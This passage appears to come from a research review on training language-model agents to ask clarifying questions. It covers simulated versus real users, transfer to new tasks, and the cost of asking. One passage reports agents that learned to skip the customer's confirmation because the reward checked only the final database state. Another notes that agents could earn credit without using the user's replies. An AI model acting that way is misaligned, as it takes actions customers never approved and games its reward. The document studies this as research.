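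The airline gain is harder to explain because Qwen3-8B solved fewer airline tasks when it had the customer's full intentions from the start and no clarifier (16 percent) than when it had vague instructions and the trained clarifier (17.3 percent). Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent copes better with details that arrive one at a time, but the difference is less than one task in 50 and could easily be chance. Either way, full information improved this agent's airline results by less than two points, so missing information was not its main problem. The stronger agents had more to gain from good questions because they could do more with the answers.

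## Does what is learned from simulated users hold with other users?

The customers in the airline and retail tests were language models, as were the users in almost every experiment so far. A typical simulated user has the full request and answers every relevant question truthfully and at once, however many it is asked. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o plays the user, and its instructions include the right clarifying question and the answer to it. GPT-4o gives that answer if the tested model's question means the same as the prepared one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant".

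Some of the simulated users that Sun and colleagues designed for PPP are less ideal. Some answer only multiple-choice questions, and others reply "I don't know" to anything technical. In UserRL's Intention game, the model that replies to the agent has no access to the hidden details, so it makes up plausible preferences. A separate model call gives the agent credit for each hidden detail that its question touches on, so the agent can score well without using the reply.

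Ideal users make questions look more valuable than they are. In the first section, acting on the ambiguous churn table had an expected regret of four hours, and asking meant waiting half an hour. An ideal user answers immediately, so asking always looks worthwhile. But if a busy manager gives a usable answer only one time in ten, asking saves 24 minutes on average and takes 30, so the agent should act on its best guess. A model trained only with ideal users may therefore ask too much. It may also learn to proceed after any reply, because the replies in training were always complete.

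Real people behave differently from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave more information up front and objected less often when something went wrong. An agent has less need to ask such customers questions, so testing with them could hide a failure to ask.

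In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users, the simulators made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

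### Swapping one simulator for another

A cheap way to check whether a model has merely adapted to its training partner is to change the partner. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5-Nano as the user and then tested it with four other models on the same task, finding the functions behind vague bug reports:

| Simulated user | Score for finding functions | Sessions that took little effort from the user | Sessions that followed the user's preferences |
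|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 56 | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 57 | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 75% | 92% |

The agent found the functions about equally well with every user. The effort figures vary more, perhaps because the simulator also rates how hard each question is to answer, so changing the simulator changes the rater too. All the trained agent's scores are well above the untrained agent's scores with GPT-5-Nano (39, 44 percent and 69 percent). But Sun and colleagues didn't test the untrained agent with the other simulators, so we don't know how much training improved the scores with those users. All five simulators are also OpenAI models and play the same kinds of user.

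Kong and colleagues trained InfoPO with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, then tested it with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-4o-mini under stricter instructions meant to prevent user errors. On the long customer-service tasks, the average score rose from 0.173 to 0.215 with GPT-4.1 and to 0.203 with the stricter instructions. In collaborative programming and the UserRL games, it rose by at most 0.022. Again there is no untrained model for comparison, and a more reliable user probably makes the tasks easier for any agent.

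In UserRL, Qian and colleagues simulated the user with the open model Qwen3-32B in training and GPT-4o in testing, so all the UserRL results in the previous section include a change of simulator. Agents trained with GPT-4o instead generally scored higher in those tests. This could be because agents adapt to the simulator they train with, or because GPT-4o is a better simulator to train with. Testing both groups with Qwen3-32B as well would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

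In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents both with the simulated user they had practiced with and with a different one. The two users were a smaller and a larger version of the same open model. Partway through training, each agent did better with the user it had practiced with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. By the end of training, this pattern had disappeared. The test had only 34 tasks, so both results could be noise.

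These swaps suggest that trained agents don't depend on one simulator. But Kong and colleagues deliberately made the user more reliable, and Qian and colleagues switched to a stronger model. Real users are likely to be less helpful than the training partner, so it would be more useful to test the agents with a less helpful user.

### When part of the reply is missing

Bao and colleagues degraded the simulated customer's replies by having a program replace each sentence with the word "inaudible" with a probability of 20 or 40 percent. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to a credit card, while the agent receives everything except the order number. The customer still sees its own full message, so it behaves as if it had been clear.

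The researchers trained some copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with complete replies and others with incomplete replies, then tested each copy with both kinds. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Replies in training | Shop tasks, complete replies | Shop tasks, 40% missing | Booking tasks, complete replies | Booking tasks, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
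| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% missing | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% missing | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The agent trained on complete replies lost 11 to 13 points when sentences went missing but still did better than the untrained model, so it kept most of what it had learned from ideal users. Practice with incomplete replies didn't clearly help. The largest advantage in the table, 2.5 points on booking tasks, is smaller than the 6-point spread Bao and colleagues found between three runs of a single setup. Agents trained on incomplete replies also made customers write more. In shop tasks where nothing went missing, customers wrote 29 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at 40 percent, compared with 19 with the agent trained on complete replies.

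Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. When Bao and colleagues told the booking agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked questions five times as often after an incomplete reply. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained on complete replies, but both changes were within the noise.

The timing of a question mattered more. The researchers went back to 150 places in booking conversations where something useful seemed to have been lost, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it at that point recovered 41 percent of this gain, while asking after every gap recovered only 12 percent. A later audit found labeling errors in some of the 150 cases. In the 105 that were labeled correctly, a single request recovered 25 percent.

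The agents were also poor at telling what they still needed to know. When asked which booking details the customer hadn't yet provided, they listed 62 to 65 percent of the missing details, but also 53 to 58 percent of those the customer had already given. The two rates differed by about 10 points at most. A much larger model listed 75 percent of the missing details and only 2 percent of those already given. The labeling errors affect these figures too, but the difference between the models is very large. An agent that can't keep track of what users have told it will probably ask them to repeat themselves, however patient the simulated user was in training.

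Training with ideal users had one clearly harmful effect. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was missing, the untrained agent asked again 74 percent of the time and went ahead 18 percent of the time. After training on complete replies, it went ahead 78 percent of the time. The reward checked only the final state of the shop's database, so the agent lost no reward by skipping the confirmation. With a real customer, an agent that skips it could cancel an order the customer wanted to keep.

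The training method seems to have mattered more than the simulated user the agent trained with. Bao and colleagues' method has the agent write down what it needs and what is missing, then compares attempts that reach the same situation. An agent trained this way, only on complete replies, completed 80.8 percent of booking tasks when 40 percent of sentences were missing, compared with 74.6 percent after ordinary training. InfoPO also helped a smaller agent, which completed 74.8 percent under the same conditions, compared with 63.7 percent. Real users pose a harder problem than this test, because someone who forgets to mention a budget leaves no marker that anything is missing.

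*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones, who might end the conversation early. Both models got fewer answers from patient users when they chose when to stop than when they followed a schedule based on the number of missing details. The drop was 1.9 answers for the model trained with patient users and 4.8 for the one trained with impatient users. The second model had apparently learned to stop early with all users, including those who would have answered more questions. It had no clear advantage with impatient users.

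### Tests with people

To test CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They had to continue for at least eight turns and then rate the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. This seems to be the difference in the share of people who rated their document 9 or higher, which was 56.9 percent with CollabLLM and 39.3 percent with the untrained model. These percentages are consistent with 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61, which would put the margin of error on the difference at about 18 points. An improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The share who found the assistant highly engaging showed a similar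 gap (63.8 versus 42.6 percent).

People also spent 10.4 percent less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6 percent less than with the instructed one. The instructed model took about 6 percent longer than the untrained model, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". So training worked better than a simple instruction with real users as well as simulated ones, though one participant said that CollabLLM had also asked them "to repeat information I had already given it".

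Sun and colleagues tested PPP with 33 programmers, who worked on 100 bugs with each of three agents: PPP, the untrained Seed-OSS-36B and GPT-5. Each session began with a short message, after which the programmer answered the agent's questions or made further requests. PPP asked at least one question in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 35 percent for the other agents. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79 percent of PPP's sessions, and more often said that the other two asked too few. They rated PPP 3.75 overall, compared with 3.79 for GPT-5 and 3.45 for the untrained agent. PPP resolved 71 percent of the problems, the untrained agent 70 percent and GPT-5 85 percent. Since PPP was hardly better at fixing bugs, people seem to have preferred it to the untrained agent for how it worked with them.

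The effort that PPP's questions required also differed between simulated and real users. In training, questions that demanded a lot of work from the user stayed very rare. With people, PPP asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, as well as more easy ones. Even when the full bug report contains the answer, a person has to find the passage and explain it. The programmers could see the full report and the correct fix, so someone reporting a real bug would probably find the questions even harder to answer. Participants also complained that PPP asked too many questions, repeated some, and kept returning to the same point when participants couldn't supply a detail.

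UserRL's test was much smaller. Five doctoral students in computer science played the user in two of the games. In the guessing game Telepathy, each of the two trained agents won 32 of 41 games with the students, compared with 25 and 23 when GPT-4o played the user. But GPT-4o could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the students sometimes gave hints, such as that an event was in the past "but not that far". The students made the game easier, and no untrained agent played with them, so the higher scores are weak evidence of what the training did. They do show that a real user can be more helpful than a simulated one when the user enjoys the task and knows the answer.

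### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to play a person, as in CollabLLM and many similar projects. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. This second user left out information and was ambiguous more often. Judge models scored each conversation, and the table shows their scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

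| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, based on different conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user but only 12 with the other two. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained 20 to 22 points with all three.

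Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original assistant 58.1 percent of the time. They preferred the one trained with the role-playing user only 50.6 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Tests with a different simulator had correctly identified the better assistant, but they had also suggested a 12-point gain for the one trained with the role-playing user, which people liked no more than the original. Good results with a new simulator, like those for PPP and InfoPO, are therefore weaker evidence of a benefit to real users than they appear to be.

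This doesn't necessarily contradict the CollabLLM study, which found a benefit after training with a role-playing user. Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant and a reward that included success at the task, and their estimate was imprecise. Suh and colleagues also measured which replies people preferred overall, without counting clarifying questions. Some participants chose a reply because it was longer or better organized, so people could prefer an assistant that hadn't asked anything.

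Making the role-playing user more lifelike helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time. This rose to 59.9 percent with real people's opening messages and to 61.3 percent with personalities such as an impatient user's. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4 percent of the time, or 75.0 percent when a larger model simulated that user. Using larger models for the role-playing user made no significant difference.

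*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a more capable model might not be better at playing a user. When GPT-5 played the user, it tended to write long, heavily hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's. The researchers trained a much smaller model to write messages that a judge model couldn't tell from a real person's. In chat conversations, human participants took its message for the real one 57 percent of the time. But a simulator can sound human and still be unrealistically well informed, so this test doesn't show whether an assistant trained with it would learn when to ask.

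### New users and new tasks together

Most of these studies change the user but keep the task fairly similar, so they don't directly test transfer to new kinds of task. The studies with people differ in this respect:

| Study | People | Task with people | Was the task new to the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | 201 | Writing | No, it had practiced editing documents |
| PPP | 33 | Repairing bugs | Partly, it had practiced finding the faulty functions |
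| UserRL | 5 | Two guessing games | One of the two |
| Suh and colleagues | 283 | Writing | No, it had practiced on general chat requests |

The effect of the user may depend on the task, so the results of separate tests on new users and new tasks can't simply be combined. On their benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that training with the fine-tuned simulated user instead of the basic role-playing one helped most in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. In mathematics and coding, the choice of simulator made no significant difference. The benchmark grades only one reply at the end of a recorded conversation, so it can't show whether the effect on asking questions also varies by task.

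PPP's study comes closest to changing both the task and the users. The agent had learned to find faulty functions for simulated users, and it still asked questions when it had to repair bugs for real programmers. It asked in 98 percent of sessions, but every session began with a short, vague message, so an agent that always asks would have had nearly the same rate, 100 percent. Starting another 100 sessions with the complete bug report would have shown how often the agent asks when it doesn't need to. If it had asked in 10 of them, the margin of error would have been about 6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an agent that recognizes vague reports from one that always asks.

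## Why does asking carry over in some cases and not in others?

Zhang and colleagues' Qwen model learned to tell vague requests to an assistant from complete ones, but lost most of that ability on trivia questions. By contrast, a clarifier trained on retail conversations helped agents at least as much with airline customers as with retail ones. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Models may already be able to ask, but ordinary training may suppress that ability. Recognizing different kinds of gaps may take different skills, and choosing a good question may take skill in the task itself. Some training methods may produce narrower habits than others. The right amount of asking also depends on how much trouble a question causes, which changes from task to task.

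### An ability that training suppresses

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can already ask good questions, and that the later stages of training teach them to answer directly instead. If so, a little training on any kind of request should make a model ask clarifying questions about every kind, because it has nothing new to learn. Their main evidence is that a short instruction made Qwen ask far more often. But the instructed model asked about complete requests as readily as vague ones, so this evidence doesn't show that it can recognize when a request is missing information.

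This doesn't refute the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction. A badly chosen instruction can hide an ability, as one did for Gemini 3 Flash in the data-analysis tests.

There is more direct evidence that training can suppress asking. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* trained two models by reinforcement learning on complete problems, rewarding only correct answers. It scored them on 274 problems with a missing premise, giving the most credit for asking a question, less for a conditional answer and less still for declining. The smaller model's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and the larger one's from 29.2 to 5.3, while both became much better at mathematics.

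The answer-only reward, not better reasoning, seems to have suppressed the behavior. When about 30 percent of the practice problems lacked a premise and the reward favored asking, the larger model scored 57.2 on the faulty problems. It also solved 70 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with 69 percent after answer-only training, although it did slightly worse on easy ones (91 versus 95 percent). Models learned to decline early in training, while asking and conditional answers increased more gradually, even though a question earned more than three times the reward for declining. Suppression doesn't obviously explain why asking would return more slowly than declining, which counts slightly against that account.

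Models may also detect missing information without acting on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares models that write out long reasoning with ordinary assistant versions of the same models. Relative to how well they answered complete questions, the reasoning versions were worse at declining or asking when they should. Yet they typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then answered anyway. The prompt warned that information might be missing, so some of those mentions may echo the prompt. Still, the pattern fits Li and Gu's payphone experiment, in which training changed the decision to decline but not the detection of missing premises.

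Researchers could test this explanation with a model that hasn't been trained to ask clarifying questions. They would show it vague and complete requests from several kinds of task and ask whether each is missing anything, then briefly train it to ask clarifying questions about trivia. If the training only lifts a suppression, the model should then ask in each task about as accurately as it had judged which requests were incomplete, however little the task resembles trivia. If it had judged bug reports well but still didn't ask about the vague ones, the training would have produced a narrow habit instead.

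### Different signals for different gaps

A model may recognize a missing number in a math problem in a different way from a word with two meanings. If so, training it to ask questions should carry over better to new tasks that are missing the same kind of information as the training tasks.

*Knowing When Not to Answer*, the study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, tests part of this idea. It trained detectors on six datasets, two for each of three reasons a question can't be answered: the question omits a fact, an accompanying passage omits it, or nobody knows the answer. It then tested each detector, without adjustment, on the other datasets. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

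| Detector trained on | Tested on | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a missing fact | The other mathematics set | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages without the answer | The other passage set | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or passages | The other of the two | 0.66–0.94 |
| Questions nobody can answer | One mathematics set | 0.46–0.57 |

In all six models, the detector transferred well between datasets with the same kind of gap. Transfer between mathematics and passages depended heavily on which of the model's layers (successive stages of processing) the detector read. At the layer that worked best across all six datasets, scores between mathematics and one of the passage sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94.

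Before running the tests, the researchers decided to count a model as having separate signals for the kinds if its detectors averaged 0.65 or less on other datasets, or scored at least 0.20 lower there than on their own datasets. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose the layer using only the training dataset.

However, the clearest separation, between questions nobody can answer and mathematics, may come from the wording of the datasets. The answerable questions in the "nobody knows" sets came from different sources than the unanswerable ones, and a simple classifier using only the words scored 0.94 at telling them apart. After the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that wording could predict, detectors trained on one of these sets scored 0.77 to 0.80 on mathematics in three of the six models. The researchers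 say it is unresolved whether wording explains the separation, and this uncertainty also weakens the near-chance result described in the first section.

The same study found that transfer can fail even when the kind of gap stays the same. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the facts of a task one turn at a time, then used the single-question detectors to judge when the model had enough information. In three of the four models tested, detectors reading the middle and later layers scored between 0.20 and 0.55, so some were wrong more often than right. Those reading the first layers scored between 0.77 and 0.85, partly by relying on surface features of the text. Even the best of these detectors would have marked the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in most conversations. The form of the exchange may therefore matter as much as the kind of gap,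 which would fit the large differences between harnesses.

Whether the behavior carries over doesn't depend very closely on the kind of gap in the request either. Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on missing details, and it also got much better at correcting false premises in the same conversation format.

An experiment that varies both the kind of gap and the form of the task could show which matters more. Researchers would write trivia questions and database requests, some with several readings, some with a missing detail and some complete. They would train a model only on trivia questions with several readings. If the kind of gap matters more, the model should do better on database requests with several readings than on trivia questions with a missing detail. If the form of the task matters more, the opposite should happen.

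### Skill in the task itself

If choosing what to ask takes skill at the task, a trained model might ask at the right time in a new field but about the wrong thing, especially in fields where it reasons poorly.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates the choice of which question to ask. Each underspecified problem lacks exactly one necessary fact, and the model picks a question from a list. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, the model needs to know how many she had at the start. The logic problems give rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the model must identify which unknown trait would settle a question about Alice. In the planning problems, it must find out where a block is to work out the shortest way to rearrange a stack.

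| Model, without examples | Mathematics in words | Mathematics in equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 97% | 27% | 24% |

No model reached 50 percent on logic or planning, even with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. The models chose from lists averaging 38 choices in logic and 46 in planning, so the best scores were still well above what guessing would give.

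Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, and nobody seems to have published newer results for the logic and planning problems. Models have become far better at reasoning since then, so current ones would probably score much higher. The relationship between solving problems and asking questions is more likely to have stayed the same.

Being able to solve a problem helps a model choose the right clarifying question, but it isn't enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of every logic problem, yet it picked the right question for only 37 percent of them. Choosing a question may be harder than following the rules from known facts, because the model has to work out which unknown fact would settle the answer whatever its value turned out to be. In planning, the model's score rose from 47 to 54 percent when only the problems it could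 solve were counted.

The ability to notice a gap was also only weakly related to the ability to identify it. Li and colleagues measured both on variants of the same problems and found rank correlations of about 0.1 in logic and planning and under 0.3 in mathematics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two abilities always rise and fall together.

In simple mathematics, the evidence fits suppression of asking better than lack of skill. When Zhao and colleagues turned the *QuestBench* mathematics problems into open conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained the missing value in 34 percent of them and GPT-4.1 in 32 percent. Older models had picked the right question from a list about 90 percent of the time. The formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer models could presumably have identified the question and mostly didn't ask it.

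In long agent tasks, runs with better questions succeed more often. Pu and colleagues had a judge model look for faults in agents' questions. It found that agents had asked for too little in 26 percent of all runs with questions, and in 48 percent of those that failed. Poor questions may have caused some of the failures, but a hard task could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

The detector study supports the same conclusion. Letting the detectors decide when a model should ask during a conversation raised success by 14 to 28 percentage points over asking equally often at random moments. But perfect knowledge of when information was missing would have added at most another 8 points, and one of the four models did worse with perfectly timed questions than when left alone. That model's remaining trouble must have been what it asked or how it used the replies.

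One could test whether a trained model lacks skill in a new field by warning it in some runs that something is missing and giving it the right question to ask in others. If the warning helps as much as the question, the model can choose its own questions and needs help only with noticing gaps or deciding to ask. If the warning helps little and the question helps a lot, the model lacks skill in the task.

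### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation may teach a model the phrasing and subjects of the example conversations along with the habit of asking, while reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. The two methods should therefore give similar results on familiar requests and diverge as tasks become less like those in training.

Zhao and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and the same way of constructing conversations. On their own test, the model asked needless questions in 11 percent of conversations after imitation and 3 percent after reinforcement learning. Outside the training subjects, imitation lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 31 to 27 percent and raised it on reasoning puzzles from 51 to 57 percent. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 50 percent on the science questions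 and 76 percent on the puzzles. As described earlier, the score on medical conversations fell by half after imitation.

The science questions and puzzles in this comparison had no missing information to ask about, so the results show how training affected answering, not whether asking transferred. The same judge scored the answers and supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning, which may have favored that method. *IntelliAsk* (2026) also reports that imitation failed to improve a model's questions, but those questions were criticisms of research papers, and writing them is a different skill from asking what a user wants.

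The text-to-SQL experiment described earlier is better evidence, because only reinforcement learning helped the model find the readings of ambiguous questions in a new collection. But imitation can transfer well too. The small model trained by He and colleagues learned from labeled examples and did about as well in new subjects as in its original ones. Removing the look-alike requests from its training hurt its performance far more than changing the subject did, so the choice of examples may matter more than the method, at least for near transfer.

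The reward can matter as much as the training method. Both trained versions of the retail clarifier used reinforcement learning, but only the one rewarded for information gain also helped with airline customers.

Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation are hard to interpret because the two methods also expose the model to different conversations. To separate the effect of the method from that of the conversations, researchers could train one model by reinforcement learning, record its successful conversations, and train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. If the copy asks equally well in a task unlike those in training, the difference came from the conversations rather than the method. The test would need several runs of each method, and both training and testing would need to include requests that require no clarification.

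### What a question costs

A model may recognize gaps in a new task and still ask at the wrong rate, because its threshold for asking suits the old task. Suppose two models each ask a clarifying question on roughly 11 percent of vague bug reports. The first almost never asks when a report is complete, while the second asks on about 5 percent of complete reports. Both look as if their training failed to transfer, but the first is much better at telling vague reports from complete ones (a d′ of 1.5, compared with 0.36). Lowering its threshold could widen the gap between its asking rates on vague and complete reports from about 10 percentage points to 55. Lowering the second model's threshold could widen its gap to only 14 points.

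*Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a threshold that didn't transfer. The researchers used their detectors as a switch that made a model decline whenever the estimated chance of a gap passed 50 percent, after setting the switch on other datasets. It made two models decline 94 to 99 percent of the mathematics problems and none of the questions in one passage set, although half of each set was unanswerable. Within each dataset, the detectors still mostly ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance. But no single threshold worked well for both datasets, and a one-line instruction to decline when necessary did better than the switch at every setting.

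A model could adjust its threshold if someone told it what a question costs. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, to do this. Its prompt states two costs, and the reward is:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

The model can answer directly, give an answer for each of several readings, or first ask one question. Its score is its accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus penalties for asking (set by α) and for long answers (set by β). In training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, for example, the model should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20. When β is low, it may do better to answer for several readings without asking.

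For each request and pair of costs, the researchers sampled many conversations with a simulated user and found which strategy earned the highest average reward across the request's possible meanings. They then trained the model to imitate the best conversations that used that strategy. They repeated this three times, with trivia questions from AmbigQA and financial questions from PACIFIC.

On the trivia questions, the trained model asked in 55 percent of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43 percent when the penalty, α, was 2, and 18 percent when it was 20. Instructions alone worked less reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties in its prompt, asked more often as the penalty increased, from 24 to 50 percent. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but the drop was smaller than the trained model's, from 34 to 22 percent.

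Berant and colleagues also tested the model with costs it had not seen in training. Its ask rate changed smoothly, and the rate at each new cost was between the rates at the nearest familiar costs. The model had evidently learned more than a separate habit for each number. But this is a fairly easy kind of generalization, since only the stated costs were new and the questions were the same kind as in training.

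Adjusting the overall rate of asking is also easier than choosing the right requests to ask about. When α, the penalty for asking, rose from 0 to 20, the model made the right change in 45 percent of the trivia cases where its best strategy changed, and in 62 percent of the financial ones. Averaged over all penalties, it asked about 43 percent of ambiguous financial questions and 21 percent of clear ones, compared with 18 and 5 percent before training. Its discrimination, the gap between those two rates, rose from 13 to 22 points, but its d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.64. Averaging over different thresholds lowers d′ somewhat, and asking about a clear question does no harm when there is no penalty, but the training still seems to have changed the threshold much more than the ability to recognize ambiguity.

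Researchers could take a model trained this way on trivia and give it some vague bug reports and some complete ones, varying the stated penalty for asking a question. If the model's threshold for asking is the only problem, then at some penalty it should ask about most of the vague reports and few of the complete ones. If the two rates change with the penalty but stay about equal, the model has learned to respond to the penalty but can't tell which reports need a question.
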